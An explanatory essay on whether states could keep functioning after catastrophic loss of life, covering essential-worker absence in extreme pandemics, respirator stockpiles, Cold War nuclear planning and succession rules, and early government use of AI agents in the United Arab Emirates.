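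One useful way to rank jobs is by how much society depends on them. Primary workers supply food, water, power and law enforcement, or make protective equipment. Secondary workers make the parts and do the repairs that primary services need within weeks or months. Life-saving workers, such as nurses, prevent many deaths, but under this ranking society could hold together without them.

Mulhall and colleagues used these categories to estimate the minimum number of vital workers in the United States. They started from the 55 million people governments classed as essential during COVID-19. They removed restaurant and shop workers, assuming that food would go straight to people's homes. They kept half of energy and telecommunications workers, a fifth of health workers, and a fifth of the armed forces to keep order. This left about 14 million people. A more generous definition gave 45 million,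 and their central estimate is 27 million, about 8 percent of the population.

Patel and colleagues arrived at 16 million by updating a government advisory council's 2007 count for growth in the labour force. The two studies differ mainly over which work a country could suspend. These cuts are based on judgment, because nobody has tried to run the United States with a quarter of its essential workers.

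ALLFED's minimum count includes no judges, tax officials or ministry staff. Many of them could work from home for a few months, as they did in 2020, as long as the power and telephones worked. A government that protected only the workers in ALLFED's count would keep its people supplied, but it could lose much of its administration if the outbreak killed officials at the same rate as everyone else.

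### How fast an outbreak could reach them

Patel and colleagues examined three kinds of outbreak, which they call fast, silent and saturating. In each, they assumed a nearly worst-case disease and a nearly best-case response, to see whether existing equipment would be enough even if everyone behaved well. The disease kills everyone it infects, but the government acts immediately after the first death, the public obeys completely, and a vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days later.

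In the fast outbreak, the number of infections doubles every 3.43 days, the rate estimated for China's Hubei province after its lockdown in January 2020. The time until half of the 16 million vital workers have caught the disease is:

days = 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000 ÷ 1) ≈ 79

The logarithm is the number of doublings, about 23, needed to go from one infected worker to eight million. The vaccine would arrive at least 51 days too late. Even if the first death came at once, the vaccine would arrive in time only if infections took at least about 5.7 days to double. If an attacker infected 1,000 vital workers on the first day, half the workforce would have the disease by about day 44.

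Patel and colleagues call their 50 percent threshold arbitrary. The outbreak would reach a quarter of the workers only one doubling, or about three and a half days, before it reached half. But services would be much more likely to survive the loss of a quarter of their workers than the loss of half. In the example of the ten power stations, half the operators are too few to keep all ten running reliably, while three quarters would usually be enough if absences were independent.

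The RAND researchers acknowledge that the formula exaggerates the speed of the last few doublings, since an outbreak slows as fewer people remain to infect. They also doubt that a disease this lethal and contagious is biologically possible. The speed alone is realistic, since Gopal and colleagues report that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of North Americans and about half of Europeans within 100 days of its identification. Nobody has observed a disease that spread this fast and also killed most of the people it infected.

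A silent outbreak spreads widely before anyone shows symptoms, so protective equipment would come out of storage too late. To detect one, Patel and colleagues recommend daily genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Gopal and colleagues describe a similar "Stealth" pandemic, in which a virus like a fast-spreading HIV infects most of humanity in months and begins to kill years later. Governments in southern Africa were able to replace the staff they lost to AIDS partly because most potential recruits were healthy. In a Stealth pandemic, most recruits would be infected too, although researchers would have some time to find a treatment before people began to die.

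In a saturating outbreak, the pathogen multiplies in the environment, so workers could catch it outdoors or from unfiltered air even if they met nobody. They would need sealed suits and shelters supplied with filtered air. RAND recommends building and testing prototypes, which suggests that countries are least prepared for this kind of outbreak.

### Deaths, illness and fear

The RAND calculation counts a worker as lost from the moment of infection, which is reasonable if the disease kills everyone who catches it, but most diseases don't. Suppose half of all workers catch an infection over 100 days and each misses two weeks. On average, only 7 percent would be absent at any time, though more would be at the peak. This explains how countries could keep their services running while Omicron infected so many people.

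Early data from COVID-19 show even less absence. In *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations*, Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues used the US government's main monthly labour survey to count full-time employees who had worked less than 35 hours in a particular week because of illness, injury or quarantine. In April 2020 the share was 2.2 percent, close to normal for the time of year. It was clearly higher in some jobs that people could not do from home.

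| Occupation | Expected absence, April | Observed absence, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including childcare | 2.1 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Healthcare support | 2.4 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Production, including meat processing | 2.3 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Transport and moving goods | 2.5 percent | 3.6 percent |

Absence did not rise among maintenance workers or in protective services such as policing. These findings are observed rather than modelled, but they are weak evidence about an extreme pandemic because only a small share of Americans had caught COVID-19 by April 2020 and the disease killed few people of working age. The survey also left out people who had lost or quit their jobs, and it did not count employees who stayed away only because they were afraid.

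Absence to care for relatives is harder to measure. *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19* (White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 80 publications by researchers from Columbia University and the Chicago electricity company ComEd, found no data on it. Later surveys partly filled this gap. At the height of the Omicron wave in January 2022, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey found that about 8.8 million American adults were not working because they had COVID-19 symptoms or were caring for someone who did. Roughly 3 million more gave fear of catching or spreading the virus as their reason. Not all of these people had jobs to stay away from, so the figures don't measure absence from vital work.

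Fear kept some vital workers at home. *What to Do When Scared Workers Don't Report to Work* (Smith 2020), an article for personnel managers, describes essential workers refusing to come in during April 2020. Need for money has the opposite effect. The Roosevelt Institute's *Understanding the COVID-19 Workplace* describes a survey in which essential workers in financial hardship were especially likely to say they would go to work with a fever. Doing so would keep a plant staffed for a few days but could infect the rest of the shift.

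The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 is better evidence about the effects of fear of a very lethal disease. It infected only about one Liberian in 400, but rice yields fell by 12 percent nationally and by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute the losses largely to fear of infection. Restrictions on travel and gatherings also kept people from their fields, so fear may not explain the whole decline. Even so, the harvest loss was far out of proportion to the number of farm workers the disease killed.

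Surveys about hypothetical outbreaks suggest that absence could be much higher than it was in 2020. *Willingness and Ability of Essential Workers to Work During the Pandemic* describes a study, published by Robyn Gershon and colleagues in 2010, of hospital, police, ambulance, fire, public health and prison staff in Nassau County, near New York City. About 80 percent said they would be able to report for duty in a serious pandemic and 65 percent said they would be willing, but only 49 percent said both. Transport and family duties limited ability, and fear of infection limited willingness. People's predictions about themselves are unreliable, though, and a nurse who expects to stay at home may go in when colleagues ask for help.

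Fear could easily matter more than death in the example of the ten power stations. If a disease kills one operator in ten and nobody else stays away, all ten sites will almost certainly run. If four in ten of the survivors also stay at home, only 54 percent of operators are available and the chance that all ten sites run falls to about 50 percent. Absences caused by fear are not independent either, since a single news report about a dead operator could empty several control rooms on the same day.

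A government can try to bring back workers who stay away out of fear by offering pay, better equipment or honest information about the risk, but it would have to train replacements for those who died.

### Whether survivors would need less

A country that had lost half its people would need less food, water and electricity, so its stocks would last longer. If a country has enough stored food for 90 days and half its people die on day 30, the remaining food will last the survivors until day 150, provided it doesn't spoil. With 120 days to reorganise instead of 60, the government could train drivers and reopen the most important plants.

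This reply is quite persuasive for work that varies with the population, such as delivering food, but weaker for fixed functions. Operators have to watch a high-voltage line whether it serves a million homes or half a million, and a dam stays the same size. A sudden fall in demand can also cause trouble. Mulhall and colleagues warn that companies could overload or damage equipment if they fail to forecast sharp changes in electricity use.

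Timing also limits how much lower demand would help. Illness and fear keep workers away from their jobs while nearly everyone is still alive and needs food. Deaths reduce demand only later, so the worst shortage could come in the first few weeks of an outbreak.

Governments and companies have often responded to staff shortages by dropping less urgent work. In October 1918, influenza kept so many telephone operators in Philadelphia at home that the company asked people to make only calls required by the epidemic or the war. During COVID-19, American meat processing fell by as much as 40 percent, and a third of water utilities reported staff shortages and effects on their operations. People ate other food, and tap water kept flowing almost everywhere.

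These cases show that modern services can run at a reduced level, at least for a while, but some maintenance can't wait long. Nuclear power stations need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists close together. A country like France, which gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, could postpone some of that work through one wave of disease but not for years.

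Mulhall and colleagues cite estimates that if industry did fail, yields of major crops would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the following year, even without a shortage of farm labour. These figures come from models because no modern country has lost its industry while keeping most of its people.

### Protecting the crews

Much of this danger would disappear if vital workers could avoid infection and trusted their protection. Disposable N95 masks would probably not be enough against a disease as contagious as measles. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which N95s blocked only 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when worn correctly, and less when worn loosely. The main alternatives are elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, and powered respirators, which blow filtered air over the wearer's face.

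ALLFED estimated whether the United States would have enough of these in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Mulhall and colleagues published the latest version of the study in April 2026 and again concluded that demand would far exceed supply. The figures below come from the March 2025 version. Many quantities were uncertain, such as how many respirators private companies own, so the researchers gave each a range of values and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times.

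| Respirators in the United States | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 million | 16 to 65 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86 to 2.7 million |
| All that could reach workers quickly | 7.1 million | 4.2 to 12 million |

The highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of demand, so the conclusion holds anywhere within the two ranges. The researchers based those ranges on market reports, older surveys and their own assumptions, so the conclusion is only as reliable as those sources. About 4.8 million of the respirators within reach are rubber masks in private workplaces, and nobody has shown that a government could collect and redistribute them in time.

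The estimate is more hopeful for manufacturing. The workers who make and deliver protective equipment, and the energy and telecommunications workers who support them, would need only about 270,000 respirators, and national stockpiles hold around 440,000. If a government protected these workers first, they could keep making more equipment.

Researchers disagree about which respirator to buy. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling elastomeric masks and combining them with equipment that cleans the air in vital workplaces. In simulated work, these masks reduce the particles a wearer breathes in by an average factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. Gopal and colleagues say that most users would not get even a tenfold reduction without a fit test, which is impractical for millions of people. American regulators also credit the masks with only a tenfold reduction, because they base the figure on the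 worst-fitted wearers rather than the average. Both positions could be right, since a mask that works well on average may be enough to slow an outbreak, but workers deciding whether to go in will probably think about colleagues whose masks leaked.

Gopal's group would therefore prefer a comfortable powered respirator that needs no fitting, with a target cost of about $200. At that price, 33 million would cost $6.6 billion, a modest sum for the US government, but the device would first have to be designed and approved. As a simpler start, the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that federal agencies and organisations that receive federal preparedness money have at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee.

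Such stockpiles might pay for themselves by reducing absences. Mir-Montazeri (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Protective Equipment Stockpiles for Reducing Essential Worker Absenteeism*, modelled absence from illness and absence from behaviour separately. In the most severe of three pandemics, reusable respirators cost €5.13 for each day of absence they prevented, and disposable ones €9.72. The model assumes that wearers are protected as well as the filter's efficiency implies, so it probably overstates the cost-effectiveness of both kinds.

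Companies can also protect crews from infection by housing them at work. During COVID-19, some workers lived on site for about a month to keep water plants, electricity grids and factories running, and in some cases a second team quarantined at home before replacing them. Control room crews therefore have a tested way to get through one wave. Housing millions of farm and food workers safely would be much harder. Migrant farm workers in crowded employer housing had more infections during COVID-19, and workers with children or elderly parents may refuse to leave them for a month.

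Mulhall and colleagues also recommend preparing shortwave radio, emergency water treatment, and vehicles that run on wood gas in case these measures fail. They suggest that local community networks could take over some government and policing if the usual authorities struggled to function. Such networks might keep many people alive, but a national government that could not direct or tax them would have lost much of its state capacity in those areas.

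## What Cold War planners thought would break a state

A nuclear attack could kill vital workers and destroy their power stations within hours, whereas an extreme pandemic would remove the workers over weeks but leave the stations standing. From the 1950s, British and American officials tried to estimate how much nuclear damage would stop a government from functioning. They needed an estimate to prepare their own countries for an attack and to decide how many weapons would be enough to threaten the Soviet Union.

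### The Strath report

In the winter of 1954–55 William Strath, who ran the British government's Central War Plans Secretariat, led a group of officials studying what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. They assumed that the Soviet Union would drop ten bombs of ten megatons each, mainly on large cities and without warning. Each bomb would have been about 500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The group estimated that the attack would kill 12 million people and seriously injure or disable another 4 million (Hall 2026, *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*).

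The Strath report called this the loss of nearly a third of the population, but that share includes the injured. Britain had about 51 million people, so the dead would have been slightly less than a quarter of the population, roughly half the share England lost to the Black Death. But Strath's group expected much worse disorder than England had suffered then. Radioactive dust would drift 100 to 200 miles from each explosion, and survivors would have to stay under cover for a week or so, cut off from their neighbours. The report warned of a "grave risk of total and irretrievable collapse" in the most contaminated areas. It also expected civil control to collapse, at least for a time, where several bombs fell close together.

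These predictions were about particular areas, and the report conceded that nobody could forecast how the nation as a whole would react. Waller (2026), in *How Britain Planned For Nuclear War*, writes that Strath's committee thought such losses would be enough to cause the complete breakdown of the state. The passages Hall quotes don't support a conclusion that firm.

### JIGSAW's definition of breakdown

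Another British group studied the same question from the attacker's side. Lord Mountbatten, then head of the Royal Navy, set it up in 1956, and from 1959 it was known as the Joint Inter-Service Group for the Study of All-Out War, or JIGSAW. According to Peter Hennessy's *The Secret State* (2002), the group held that a country had broken down when its government could no longer ensure that its orders were carried out, either because the machinery of control had failed or because most people were too busy trying to survive.

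Ainslie's *Unacceptable Damage* (2013) reports that JIGSAW estimated a nation would break down if an attack affected half of its population or three quarters of its city dwellers. JIGSAW counted many more people as affected than would die. Once an attack had destroyed between 30 and 50 percent of a city's buildings, it counted everyone in the city and many people nearby. Ainslie campaigned against nuclear weapons, but he worked largely from declassified government files.

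On this measure, a country could break down even if most of its people survived. Suppose Marenia has ten million people, six million of them in cities. Bombs hit cities with a combined population of 4.5 million, destroying 40 percent of the buildings and killing one in five people there. Three quarters of Marenia's city dwellers are affected, so JIGSAW would have expected the country to break down, although only 900,000 people, or 9 percent of the population, have died.

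JIGSAW derived its thresholds from the Second World War. It compared the damage to Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, and concluded that Japan had broken down before the atomic bombs fell. This is doubtful by the group's own definition. The emperor announced Japan's surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, and over the following weeks several million soldiers, many of them overseas, laid down their arms as ordered. Some officers had tried to stop the broadcast but failed. Japan's war economy had collapsed, but its government could still get people to obey an extremely unwelcome order. Four countries are also very few to derive a threshold from, especially if the clearest example of breakdown is open to question.

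JIGSAW's estimates of how many weapons it would take to break down the Soviet Union varied widely. One estimate was 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads. Lowering the threshold for breakdown from three quarters of the urban population to half reduced that to between 100 and 200. Another calculation gave 17,670.

British ministers never tried to buy a force based on the higher figures. In 1959 a committee on the future of the deterrent chose 40 cities as a target, and JIGSAW calculated that 44 one-megaton weapons dropped on them would kill 38 million people. The committee's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought the number of cities arbitrary and proposed ten. The air force said ten was too few, the Treasury wanted a low number because it would be cheaper, and ministers settled on 15. In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee decided that losing 20 cities would be unacceptable to Soviet leaders, but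 that losing even the five largest would put them at an unacceptable disadvantage to the United States. One Polaris missile submarine could destroy five cities, and two could destroy 20.

Planners kept the idea of breakdown for individual cities. In the early 1970s they assumed that a city would cease to function if half its buildings were severely damaged and half its people killed. In 1978 they lowered both figures to 40 percent. That same year David Owen, the foreign secretary, suggested that the ability to kill a million people would be enough to deter an attack, and Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, replied that this was about ten times too low. Quinlan later admitted that officials had mostly looked at what their existing or planned weapons could do and then considered whether that was enough. This admission, from one of the people Ainslie was criticising, supports Ainslie's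 suspicion that the weapons often determined the criteria.

Owen and Quinlan were also arguing about what would frighten Soviet leaders, not what would stop them governing. A government could find the loss of its capital intolerable and still be able to collect taxes in the rest of the country.

### McNamara's assured destruction

The best-known American threshold has the same weakness. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, said the United States should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two thirds of Soviet industry. He called this capability assured destruction. By 1968 he had lowered the requirement to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry, although nothing had happened in the meantime to suggest that governments had become easier to destroy.

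Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's former analysts, explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Pentagon had calculated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |
| 400 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
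| 800 | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,600 | 47 percent | 77 percent |

The first 100 warheads would kill 15 percent of the population because they would fall on the largest cities. Increasing the number from 400 to 800 would kill another 9 percent, or slightly more than 2 percent for each extra hundred, and would destroy almost no more industry. McNamara set his requirement near the point where more warheads would do little extra damage.

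Assured destruction was therefore based on evidence about bombs and cities, not about governments. It was also very useful in budget arguments. The air force wanted far more Minuteman missiles than the 1,000 that McNamara eventually approved, and a fixed standard let him say that the country already had enough. Enthoven and Smith defended the standard as a reasonable judgment about what would deter an attack, and it may well have been. But the table gives no reason to think that a state would fail after losing a quarter of its people but carry on after losing a sixth.

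The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, or roughly one in seven, along with much of its western industry, and its government remained in firm control afterward. But those deaths were spread over four years, and the government had time to move factories east and receive supplies from its allies. It could have done neither in a nuclear war that lasted a day.

### Hirshleifer's search for a collapse

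Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, looked for historical cases in which a major disaster had caused a society to collapse. His *Disaster and Recovery: A Historical Survey* (1963) covered the defeated American Confederacy, Russia after the 1917 revolution, and Germany and Japan after the Second World War. A second study in 1966 added the Black Death in western Europe. He found no support in these cases for the belief that mass disaster inevitably leads to social collapse or self-reinforcing economic decline.

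Recovery was often slow, but Hirshleifer blamed much of the delay on bad policy. After the revolution the Bolsheviks seized grain from the peasants, who responded by sowing less. Farming and trade revived after the Bolsheviks abandoned the policy in 1921. In occupied Germany, price controls and a nearly worthless currency discouraged people from selling what they produced until the currency reform of June 1948. In both countries the authorities could still enforce orders at least some of the time, but those orders contributed to the delay. A government that survives may therefore not help its people recover.

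Bombed cities also recovered faster than many people had expected. The US Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1946 that the undamaged parts of Hiroshima had electricity again the day after the atomic bomb, and that trains were running through the city within 48 hours. Perhaps 140,000 of the city's about 350,000 people had died by the end of 1945. But the railway workers, doctors and soldiers who came to help were from places the bomb had not touched. If every large city in Japan had been hit on the same morning, restoring Hiroshima's train service would have taken much longer.

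The main problem with applying Hirshleifer's argument to nuclear war is outside help. Germany and Japan had American food and money, and the southern states rejoined a country with a working government. His evidence refutes the claim that collapse is certain, but it can't show that collapse would be unlikely after an attack much larger than anything in his survey.

### The race between stocks and production

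In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, published *The Effects of Nuclear War*. It examined attacks ranging from one or two bombs on a single city to the use of a large part of the Soviet arsenal. Estimates of the American dead in the largest attack ranged from about 20 million to 160 million, or less than a tenth to nearly three quarters of the population. Much of the difference depended on how many people had left the cities or found shelter.

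The agency was more guarded than either Strath or Hirshleifer. It thought the effects that could not be calculated were at least as important as those that could, and it declined to predict whether the country would recover. It described recovery as a race to restart production while survivors lived on stored goods. If production caught up with consumption before the stores ran out, the economy could begin to grow again. If it did not, hungry and exhausted people would produce still less.

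A simple formula gives the time available:

days = S / (1 − p)

S is the number of days the stores would last if nobody produced anything, and p is the share of survivors' needs that current production meets. Suppose Marenia has enough stored food to feed its ten million people for 90 days. A plague kills half of them, so the food would last the survivors 180 days. If farms and mills still meet 40 percent of the survivors' needs, the food would last 300 days, which is probably long enough to reach a harvest.

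If bombs instead killed the same five million people in one day and burned four fifths of the food, the rest would last the survivors 36 days. It would last 40 days if damaged roads and mills still allowed production of a tenth of what the survivors needed. The share of people killed would be the same, but the government would have less than a seventh of the time to act, and far fewer telephones and lorries.

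Much of the disagreement between Strath and Hirshleifer comes from the difference in physical damage between a plague and a nuclear attack. The plague left England's barns and mills standing, while a nuclear attack would destroy transport, communications and supplies within hours of killing their owners.

In Exercise Grass Seed, a 1966 training scenario, British planners imagined a two-megaton bomb exploding near Bristol. Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*, an online history by Steve Fox, recounts the scenario. The bomb kills 80,000 people in the city. Twenty days later the survivors still have plenty of meat and some flour, but the mills and bakeries lack fuel and water. Petrol sits in underground tanks because there is no electricity to pump it out. The official in charge of the region speaks on the radio for five minutes each day, but most people don't hear him because few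 own a battery-powered set. Villages form armed squads to keep refugees out and their own supplies in. The army breaks down the barricades with tanks and restores a fragile order within three weeks.

The scenario is evidence of what officials feared and how they thought supplies would fail, but not of how people would behave, because its planners chose both the riots and the date they ended.

They also had no reason to consider the climate. In 1983 researchers first warned in detail that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. The figure depends on uncertain assumptions about how much smoke would rise and how well countries would share food. If it is even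 roughly right, countries that had not been bombed would also be running out of food stocks, and few would have any to spare for others.

### Keeping a government alive

Strath's group had recommended moving vulnerable people out of the cities, building shelters at home and storing food, fuel and medicine. Ministers rejected most of this because of the cost, as Arnold (2014) describes in *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack*. Critics put the price of the shelters at more than £1,000 million. By 1957 civil-defence spending was half what it had been in 1952, and the government admitted in a defence paper that there was no way to protect the population adequately. A 1960 review then emphasised plans for keeping the government running during a nuclear war. Arnold concludes that "survival" increasingly came to mean the survival of the state.

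Continuity of government, the American name for such plans, relies on successors, dispersed sites and delegated powers. If Marenia's finance minister dies, an official named in advance takes over. That official works from a second office, far from the capital, with copies of the tax records. If nobody can reach either office, a standing order lets each provincial treasurer spend money without approval. These measures cost little compared with sheltering ten million people.

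Britain first planned to move its central government to an underground headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire. More powerful and accurate missiles made it unwise to rely on one site, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made planners doubt that they would have a week's notice to fill it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan later told Parliament that he had taken no special civil-defence measures during the crisis. He may have feared that visible preparations would make war more likely. That danger would be a serious weakness in any plan that depends on leaders leaving early.

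Later plans scattered the government instead. Waller describes how ministers would have gone to remote parts of the country, or to sea aboard the royal yacht *Britannia*, in the hope that one would survive to become prime minister. Ministers serving as regional commissioners would have taken full control of their areas until a national government could resume.

The commissioners would have had almost unlimited legal power. According to Fox's *Struggle for Survival*, they could have set up emergency courts whose verdicts allowed no appeal and imposed whatever penalties they thought fit. In Michael Mann's terms, this was despotic power, and their infrastructural power was much weaker. A headquarters in the 1970s would have had a nominal staff of about 180 and would have depended on local councils, nationalised industries, the police and whatever troops it could get to carry out its decisions.

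Those bodies might not have cooperated. In 1957 the London borough of St Pancras stopped its civil-defence work in protest against nuclear weapons. The government sent in a commissioner, who did the work at the council's expense, and a new council leadership ended the protest about a year and a half later. That remedy needed money, staff and courts, all of which would have been scarce after an attack. Secrecy made matters worse, as many of the officials who attended a training course for the regional headquarters in the 1980s had not known that they were supposed to work in one.

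The course, Exercise Regard, included local rivals to the government. Thirty days after the imaginary attack, the town of Newark had declared itself independent under "an able but despotic leading citizen", and the local police had gone along with it. Elsewhere, a committee of councillors was adding members and acting as a second government for its county. In Exercise Regenerate, which planners wrote in 1981 but never ran, much of eastern Scotland had its own parliament and an army battalion to defend it. Students on the course had to decide whether to crush such rivals or recognise them. Recognising them might often have been sensible, since a local leader with food and obedient police would have had more state capacity than a commissioner with neither.

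In the early 1980s, Britain's last-resort system for connecting military commanders and politicians after a nuclear attack did not work, according to Waller. The army was also 40,000 soldiers short of what its tasks required. Waller thinks fairly small sums had made home defence highly credible by the end of the decade, but he is judging only the military preparations. The government had given up on mass evacuation, and even its best-case plans assumed more than 20 million people dead or dying.

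Britain's missile submarines are an exception. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions for their commanders to open if the government at home has been destroyed. The crew could carry out a dead prime minister's order because they are already trained and have food, power and weapons on board. A regional commissioner trying to reopen a flour mill would have had to find the equivalent workers and supplies.

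Plans of this kind thus protected leaders much better than they protected the leaders' ability to get orders carried out, because a bunker could hold a few hundred officials but not the millions of drivers, clerks and engineers who carry out their orders.

### Eighteen successors

The United States has an unusually long line of succession. If the president dies, the vice president takes over. Next in line are the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the heads of the 15 cabinet departments. That makes 18 successors, if every post is filled by someone legally eligible to be president.

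If each of them dies with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is:

P(no successor) = m^18

| Mortality | Average number of successors left | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 9 | 1 in 262,144 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 15 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.18 | 83 percent |

A disaster that killed half the population would almost certainly leave someone entitled to be president. The odds would still be good if it killed 90 percent, but poor if it killed 99 percent. A longer line of succession would easily improve them. With 44 people in line, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one survived a disaster that killed 90 percent of the population. Reaching the same chance when 99 percent died would take 459 people. State governors could provide the first 50 names.

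Independence is the weak assumption here, as it was for operators who share a control room. When the president gives the annual State of the Union address, nearly all the successors sit in one room of the Capitol, with most of Congress and several Supreme Court justices. If there is a 1 percent chance that the disaster begins with a bomb on that building during the address, the chance of losing all 18 successors is at least 1 percent. At 50 percent mortality, that is about 2,600 times the chance if their deaths were independent. Adding 400 more names to the list would not reduce this risk if they all attended too.

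For this reason one cabinet member, the "designated survivor", stays away from the speech at a secure location. This precaution works better against a single bomb than in a wider catastrophe. If the designated survivor faces the same 50 percent risk as everyone else, the chance of losing the whole line falls only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Keeping four successors in four different places would reduce it to about 0.06 percent.

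A living successor also has to be recognised. After a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, pending the vice president's return. He misstated the order of succession, leaving out the two congressional leaders ahead of him, on live television and while everyone involved was alive and in touch by telephone. A little-known secretary of agriculture, speaking by radio to a country that had lost most of its officials, would find it harder to persuade a general or a state governor to obey.

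### A Congress without a quorum

A president can govern for a while by decree, but only Congress can pass laws and approve spending. Under the Constitution, each chamber needs a majority of its members present to do business, which means 218 in a full House of Representatives. But by long practice, the House counts only living members who have been sworn in.

Because the quorum is a majority of living members, severe illness could stop the House more completely than death. If an attack killed 400 of the 435 members, the quorum would be a majority of the remaining 35, so 18 people could legally pass bills. If a disease instead left the same 400 alive but too ill to attend, the quorum would stay at 218 and the other 35 could do nothing.

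The 18 members attending the House could elect a new speaker with ten votes. Under the succession law of 1947, a speaker can replace a cabinet secretary who is acting as president, so those ten representatives, perhaps all from one region, could choose the country's leader. Their choice would be lawful, but the other regions might not accept it.

Most state governors can appoint temporary senators, but representatives must be elected, and special elections usually take months. The attacks of September 2001 made members take this delay seriously, since the fourth hijacked plane may have been heading for the Capitol. In 2003 the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel organised by two Washington research institutes, recommended a constitutional amendment that would let Congress provide for temporary replacements. The House rejected one such amendment in 2004 by 353 votes to 63.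 Opponents, led by James Sensenbrenner, the chairman of the judiciary committee, argued that House members had always been elected and always should be.

Congress chose faster elections instead. A 2005 law requires states to hold them within 49 days once the speaker announces more than 100 vacancies. That is very little time to organize an election, but a long time for the House to lack so many members during a catastrophe. Few states could run a fair election during an epidemic that had killed half their voters. The House also changed its rules in 2005 so that, after several days of failed attempts to gather a quorum, it can base the quorum on only the members who are able to respond. That deals with illness, but some lawyers doubt the rule is constitutional because the Constitution does not mention such an exception.

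In 2024 a bipartisan group of representatives proposed another amendment. Each member would leave a list of possible replacements, and the state's governor would choose one from it if the member died. This would fill seats within days and keep them with the same party. Until elections became possible, however, the country would have a House that voters had not chosen. After a very large loss of life, an appointed House seems clearly better than one with ten or twenty people. But amendments need the support of two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states, and this one has not come close.

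### Planning in 2026

Britain closed its bunkers and stopped its home-defence exercises after the Cold War. For the next thirty years the government relied on general emergency law and let its stockpiles run down. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed its priorities. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 included a chapter on home defence and resilience, the first in decades, and called for the country to rebuild its ability to move from peace to war. The government is now preparing a revised War Book, the secret manual that had told each department what to do as war approached, and plans to hold a home-defence exercise in 2027.

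In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that required a review of US national continuity plans and gave state and local governments more responsibility for preparing for disasters. This shift could help if Washington were destroyed, because local officials would be more used to acting alone. It could also leave poorer states with duties they can't pay for and make the national government less able to move supplies between states.

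Privatisation has created a difficulty for the new British plans that the old ones did not face. In the 1970s a county controller would have had representatives of the nationalised industries on his staff, and ministers could give those industries orders. Private companies now run most of Britain's electricity, gas and telephone networks, and England's water supply. Waller notes that the 2025 review expects home defence to rely far more heavily on the private sector than it did in the 1980s. An exercise that only moves ministers between bunkers would reveal little about whether those companies' engineers would come to work, or who would pay and feed them if they did.

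## Whether machines could replace the missing people

Machines don't catch diseases or stay at home out of fear, so automation is an obvious way to cover a staff shortage. To keep a government working after most people had died, machines would have to process its cases and payments, produce output it can tax, maintain power and water systems, and police the survivors. By late 2026 governments were using AI for more and more desk work, mostly under human supervision. Machines did far less physical work without human help.

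### Desk work in the United Arab Emirates and Albania

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious official plans for using AI in government. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors and services would switch to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Dubai Media Office's official record, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, says the agents will provide "autonomous execution and decision-making" and that ministers will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

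In May the government launched four agents with more modest roles, in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. They mostly assist employees, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The customer-service agent, for example, finds information for the person who answers the customer. The minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, has said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, and the government is training 80,000 federal employees to use it.

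Some local services need less human help. According to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments before anyone asks, and uses AI to process 95 percent of requests. In July the emirate of Ajman used an AI agent to renew a trade licence, the first such transaction in the country. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days, though 13 of the 16 rely on the same payment-matching system.

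These are the government's own figures, without error rates or an independent check, and an employee may still have handled a request processed with AI. In November the cabinet approved a strategy to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90 percent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Those are targets, and it is unclear what a 90 percent improvement in accuracy would mean for an office that already gets most cases right.

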